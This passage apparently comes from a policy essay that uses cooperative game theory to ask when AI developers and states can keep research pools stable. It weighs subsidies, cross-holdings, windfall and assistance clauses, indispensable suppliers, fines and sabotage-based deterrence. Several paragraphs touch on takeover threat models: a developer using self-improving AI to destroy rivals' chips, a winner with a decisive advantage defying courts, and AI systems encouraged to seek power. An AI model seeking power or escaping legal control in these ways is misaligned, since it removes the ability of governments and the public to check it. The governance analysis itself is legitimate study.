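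The United States and China have not created a laboratory of either kind. In November 2025, the European Union began a smaller project, RAISE, to pool computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. Its members are well behind the leaders, so they can gain much from pooling without giving up much of a lead.

### How well does the record fit?

| Pool | Who is outside it | State of the pool | Fit with the prediction |
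|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic | Other developers | Results published in 2025 | Good |
| Frontier Model Forum warnings | Nonmembers, including Chinese developers | Agreement announced in 2025 | Good |
| Standards for agents | Nobody | Under a shared foundation since 2025 | Good |
| Computing and equity deals | Companies outside each deal | Multiyear contracts | Unclear |
| Pax Silica | China | Growing but nonbinding | Good |
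| World AI Cooperation Organization | United States | Ratification under way | Good |
| Chip sales to China | Not a pool | Partly allowed, with new curbs | Poor |
| US-China laboratory | Not yet created | Proposals only | Good |

Counting the cases that fit the relative-position explanation overstates the evidence for it. Pools that leave the ranking unchanged also tend to be cheap, so companies and states might create them even if they did not care about relative position. There may also be no US-China laboratory simply because it would be too expensive or difficult to run.

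Competition law could explain why the leading American developers have not pooled their research or agreed to limit their output. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal, while joint work on safety carries less legal risk. Amodei asked for government help partly for this reason. But competition law doesn't prevent the United States and China from pooling, and they have followed a similar pattern, so something else must explain it between states.

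Security is the most obvious alternative explanation. A government that attaches no value to being ahead may still withhold chips because an adversary could use them in weapons. This motive is hard to separate from concern for relative position, since in Powell's model a state that fears attack behaves as if it cared about relative gains. Controls on chips with military uses therefore provide little evidence about β, and controls on purely commercial technology would provide better evidence.

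Even companies that would like to cooperate may want to keep their models' weights secret. Weights are easy to copy and impossible to take back, and each additional holder gives thieves another target. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models without taking this risk. The same concern could explain why allied governments coordinate supply chains before they share models.

Trust helps explain who joined Pax Silica first, since several founding members are longstanding American allies. It does less to explain why the group later admitted Kazakhstan, which has also signed China's agreement. Helberg said the United States was in talks with further partners with unique capabilities. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that companies share more readily when their products are less alike.

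A better test would control for these other explanations. If regulators allowed the three leading American developers to pool research under equally strict security, and the developers cared about relative position, we would expect two of them to seek a deal that excludes the third. If all three joined and stayed, law or secrecy would more likely explain why they had not pooled research before.

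## What could make pooling stable again?

In the running example, two developers always do better by leaving the pool once β exceeds 0.4. A remedy has to make staying worth more or leaving worth less, and its cost depends heavily on who receives the money.

### Subsidies

Suppose a government pays the three developers a total of T as long as they all stay. This is the outside payment that the cost of stability measures. With relative payoffs, money shared among the members also enriches each member's rivals, so a payment of T raises their total relative payoff by only (1 − β)T. The core is non-empty when

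T ≥ (3.75β − 1.5) / (1 − β).

At β = 0.6, a payment of 1.875 is enough. Each developer then has 4.625 and a relative payoff of 1.85, the same as it would get in a breakaway pair. At β = 0.9, the required payment rises to 18.75, more than the pool earns. At β = 1, no payment shared among the members works, because their total relative payoff stays at zero.

The government could instead promise money to any developer that the other two shut out. This reduces the lead that a pair gains by leaving. The smallest amount that makes pooling stable is 2.5 − 1/β.

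| Weight on relative position, β | Payment to the full pool | Payment promised to an excluded developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.875 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 18.75 | 1.39 |
| 1 | no payment works | 1.50 |

If the promise works, nobody is excluded and the government pays nothing. A developer also can't profit by provoking its own exclusion. At β = 0.6, the excluded developer would have 2.83 while its rivals had 3.5 each, which is worse for it in both absolute and relative terms than the pool, where every developer gets 4.

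The main weakness of promising to compensate the developer left behind is that it deters only developers who leave to get ahead of the others. If two developers leave to win a prize they want for its own sake, compensating the third does not reduce their gain. A government may also refuse to compensate a foreign developer that its own companies have shut out. An international fund could hold the money in advance, but money may still not make up for a state's lost security.

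### Cross-holdings

Suppose each developer owns a share σ of what each rival's business earns and keeps the remaining 1 − 2σ of its own. In the full pool, each still receives 4. If A and B leave, C's business earns less, and A and B bear part of that loss. They receive 3.5 − 1.5σ each, and C receives 2 + 3σ. As long as the shares survive the break-up, the threshold becomes

β* = (0.5 + 1.5σ) / (1.25 − 0.75σ).

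| Share of each rival, σ | Highest β with a non-empty core | Price in the earlier cartel example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 2.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 3.57 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

At one third, all three developers own equal parts of everything, so nobody can get ahead.

The most serious objection is that shared ownership raises prices, as the last column shows. A profit-seeking company that owns part of its rivals loses money when it takes customers from them, so it produces less and the price rises. At a share of one third, the price is 5, the monopoly price. The holdings that make the pool stable at any β up to 1 would therefore also end price competition. Developers could avoid much of this by exchanging shares only in their joint research or in a decisive prize, while competing for ordinary customers as before.

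The calculation also assumes that developers compare their total returns, including income from their shares. If they compare only what each business earns, a σ of 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.64 instead of 0.73. If they care only about who has the best model, the shares make no difference.

Google and Microsoft already hold stakes in Anthropic, but Anthropic holds none in them. These stakes give Google a reason not to shut Anthropic out, but they give Anthropic no matching reason to protect Google.

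### Promises to share the prize

Companies can promise to share a prize before anyone knows who will win it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI.

In the earlier gamble on a decisive advantage, donating part of the prize W makes it smaller for the full pool and for a breakaway pair alike. With W = 120, a promise to donate half raises the highest tolerable probability of a decisive outcome, p, from 2.4 to 4.8 percent. A promise to share with rivals does more. If the winners owe a fraction θ of the prize to the developer they left out, the core is non-empty when

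(1 − p) ≥ pW(1 − 3θ)/3.

A dollar promised to the excluded developer therefore stabilizes the pool as much as three dollars promised to the public. If θ is one third, a pair keeps only two thirds of the prize, which is no more than its two members would together get from an equal three-way split. The pool is then stable at every p, however large the prize.

Anthropic has pledged some of its stock to the public good. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the new fund and earlier pledges would together cover about 20 percent of the company's shares. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a base level, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). As of October, stockholders had not yet approved the plan, and Anthropic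 had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. If every developer gave away 20 percent of a prize of 120, the highest tolerable p would rise only from 2.4 to 3.0 percent. This is not a criticism of the fund's stated purpose, since Anthropic did not design the fund to hold a pool together.

Ordinary law could enforce such promises against an ordinary company. In his talk *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe says corporate law gives reason to think the clause could work, although American directors must generally act in their shareholders' interests. For English law, *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends that the contract state its purpose and impose duties of good faith, which would help a court act against a developer that deliberately evaded the contract's spirit.

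But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the court. Suppose the winners promise a third of the prize to the developer they excluded and keep the promise with probability k. The condition becomes (1 − p) ≥ pW(1 − k)/3. With W = 120, the highest tolerable p is 4.8 percent if k is 50 percent and 20 percent if k is 90 percent. To be credible, the promise would have to take effect before the win, perhaps by giving each party control over something the system needs to run. Still, a company might earn enormous profits without becoming able to defy a government, and the clause would then bind it.

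### Helping the leader

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

The clause's status is now uncertain. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, sets out five principles without repeating the promise. He expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious problems before proceeding. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, takes the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The omission does not necessarily repeal the clause, but a rival would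 be unwise to rely on it.

Even if OpenAI kept the promise, a pool might still break up. An assistance clause can prevent a dangerous final sprint, but it can also make leaving the pool more attractive. Suppose A and B think they have an 80 percent chance of beating C. With W = 120, the pool is stable as long as p is at most 5.9 percent. If C has promised to help whoever is ahead, A and B can be sure of winning, and the limit falls to 2.4 percent.

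The charter has a partial answer, because developers that broke a safety agreement might not count as safety-conscious. The case-by-case agreement could also give C a share of the prize in return for its help. Still, somebody would have to judge which project was close to success, and two companies could each claim to be the one that deserved help.

### Joint ownership

Sharing ownership from the start would avoid the need to hand over a prize later. Altman raised a version of this idea in October 2026, when he described three possible endgames to OpenAI employees, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), citing The Information. In one, the main AI companies would merge or channel their research through an international consortium modeled on CERN. In another, which Altman reportedly preferred, an international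 agency would inspect companies and enforce safety rules. In the third, which he called terrible, one company would use self-improving AI to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on.

Altman also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. A merger would address this concern only if all the main competitors joined. A company able to destroy its rivals' chips could presumably also ignore its promises to them.

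Joint owners would also have to decide whose interests their AI should serve. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that a fixed division is generally inefficient when the owners have different beliefs. In its example, a robot divides a cake between Alice, who is 90 percent sure it is red, and Bob, who is 90 percent sure it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. An even split gives each of them 20, but each expects 27 if the robot promises the whole cake to whoever is right about the color. Critch and Russell prove that, in general, an efficient policy shifts priority over time toward the owner whose beliefs better fit what the AI observes.

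For an AI pool, this kind of efficiency could be dangerous. A developer that doubted AI would be decisive would trade its claim on a decisive system for additional ordinary income. If it were wrong, it would have no claim on that system and a strong reason to break the agreement. The owners could prevent this by fixing equal control in advance and giving up the gains from trading on their different beliefs.

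### Members nobody can do without

An all-or-nothing game has an empty core unless some player has a veto. *Links Are Not Enough* (Uchiyama, 2026) applies this result to trade agreements. Three countries may accept one another's product certificates under pairwise agreements but still require a different test at each border, because nobody has reconciled the agreements. Groups of three countries can add joint checks to find such contradictions. Uchiyama scores the network by how strongly these checks register the hardest contradiction to detect. A coalition wins if it can raise the score to a chosen target.

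In data on 80 economies, all 80 together could raise the score to 0.97. No single economy is indispensable for targets up to 0.071, so the core is empty. For targets just above that, only Ukraine is indispensable, and it receives the entire surplus in the core. For a target of 0.29, ten economies are indispensable. These include Costa Rica and Japan but not Germany or France, because an economy's position in the network matters more than its size.

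The gains from an ambitious goal can therefore be easier to divide stably than those from a modest one. If a limit on superintelligence would fail unless all three leading developers observed it, each would have a veto, and no pair could achieve anything by leaving. No developer has a veto over a pool that only speeds up research, because the other two can still benefit from working together.

The reasoning in Uchiyama's paper, which does not discuss AI, also applies to chip supply. TSMC manufactures advanced chips designed by Nvidia and by Google, so it is closer to being indispensable than either designer. If no developer could win a decisive prize without a particular supplier, that supplier would get the whole prize in the core. Uchiyama also models bargaining in which randomly chosen countries propose deals. As the countries become more patient, the indispensable ones end up splitting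 the surplus equally and the others get nothing.

In the running example, suppose a supplier charges the same total fee to any group it serves, and a developer without its chips earns nothing. The fee takes a larger fraction of a pair's 7 than of the full pool's 12, so it discourages pairs from breaking away. At β = 0.6, the pool is stable if the fee is at least 3.9, which leaves each developer with at most 2.7. At β = 1, the fee must be at least 7, which leaves each with at most 1.67. Developers who each earned 3 before the supplier gained this power would be worse off in the stable pool.

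They would therefore have a strong reason to find another supplier, which would end the veto. China has the same reason to develop its own chips. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, so the arrangement could still last for some time. But a supplier that can stabilize a pool can also sell exclusive access to one side, and its government may prefer that.

Pooling can also be unstable when several parties are indispensable, because their combined demands can exceed the total gain from cooperation. In the trade network, the losses that each economy could cause by withdrawing add up to 17 times that gain. If every economy demanded more than about 6 percent of the loss it could cause, no division would satisfy them all. A similar problem could arise with AI chips if the designer, the manufacturer and the maker of the manufacturer's machines each had a veto.

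Uchiyama finds that an agreement's rule for taking effect also matters. One proposed package of 50 checks involves 47 economies. If it took effect only after all of them ratified it, they could jointly pay up to 92 percent of its value. If it applied only to the economies that ratified it, they would pay at most 14 percent, because each could refuse and still benefit from the others' checks.

The same rule would help in the earlier example, where two developers publish safety methods and the third earns 4.5 by using them without contributing. If the agreement lapses when anyone leaves, the third developer earns only 3 by leaving and prefers to stay. But the other two would sign again as a pair if β were below 0.5, so the third developer might not believe the threat. The rule also doesn't stop two developers from leaving together and signing their own agreement. Uchiyama notes that such packages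 solve the free-rider problem but not the problem of indispensable members demanding the surplus.

### Penalties for leaving

A fine lowers what a breakaway pair can earn. The table gives the smallest total fine that keeps the three developers together, depending on whether the excluded developer receives the money.

| Weight on relative position, β | Fine that no developer receives | Fine paid to the excluded developer |
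|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 2.27 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The fine can be smaller if it is paid to the excluded developer, because the payment narrows the leavers' lead by both lowering their payoff and raising the excluded developer's. But penalties must be much larger when the prize is decisive. As in the majority game, a pair certain to win must expect to lose at least a third of the prize for leaving, even if β is zero.

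Governments could penalize companies. 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* reports that Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model in some cases, including when the model could cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This would penalize dangerous development, but two companies could still leave a pool and develop AI safely together.

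The companies' own plans have weaker penalties. According to the same article, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to support evaluators inside each company and set rules for reporting incidents. They disagree about whether the new body should do its own testing. In November 2026, OpenAI also proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In the model, a rule without a penalty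 does not change a pair's payoff from leaving.

States have no court above them that could collect a fine. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another through *mutual assured AI malfunction*. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to derail the project through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks. If all the major powers believed this, none would start such a project.

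The threat of sabotage can hold the three developers together even if sabotage sometimes fails. If they care only about the prize itself, sabotage has to stop just one breakaway in three, because the pair then expects no more than the two-thirds share it gets from pooling. If they also care about relative position, with β = 0.6, sabotage that leaves nobody with the prize must succeed about 62 percent of the time. Concern for relative position also makes the threat more credible. If C, the excluded developer, can reduce the pair's winnings by 0.71 at β = 0.6, its own relative payoff rises by about 0.21, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount on sabotage. If C cared only about its own payoff, it would need another reason to retaliate, such as recovering the prize or avoiding domination.

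Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence could last. Better algorithms and hardware will eventually reduce the need for large data centers, which are the easiest targets. AI could also secure projects against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving missiles as the only threat. A state that mistakenly believed a rival was training a forbidden system could then start a nuclear crisis. Deterrence also depends on every important decision-maker knowing about the threat and believing it.

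Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because a temporary delay would give researchers and governments time to reduce the risks. Racing can also lead to war, and they cannot say whether racing or deterrence carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. Another objection is that deterrence might prolong pressure to build AI systems for use against rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power. They reply that states would probably train AI to favor their own interests anyway, so the added danger is unclear.

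One proposed alternative is enforceable agreements, with severe economic sanctions as a possible penalty. Sanctions carry less risk of immediate war, but they take time to hurt and the sanctioning countries must keep cooperating. A state expecting a decisive advantage within months might accept the sanctions, so the agreement would have to penalize small violations well before any state was close to that advantage.
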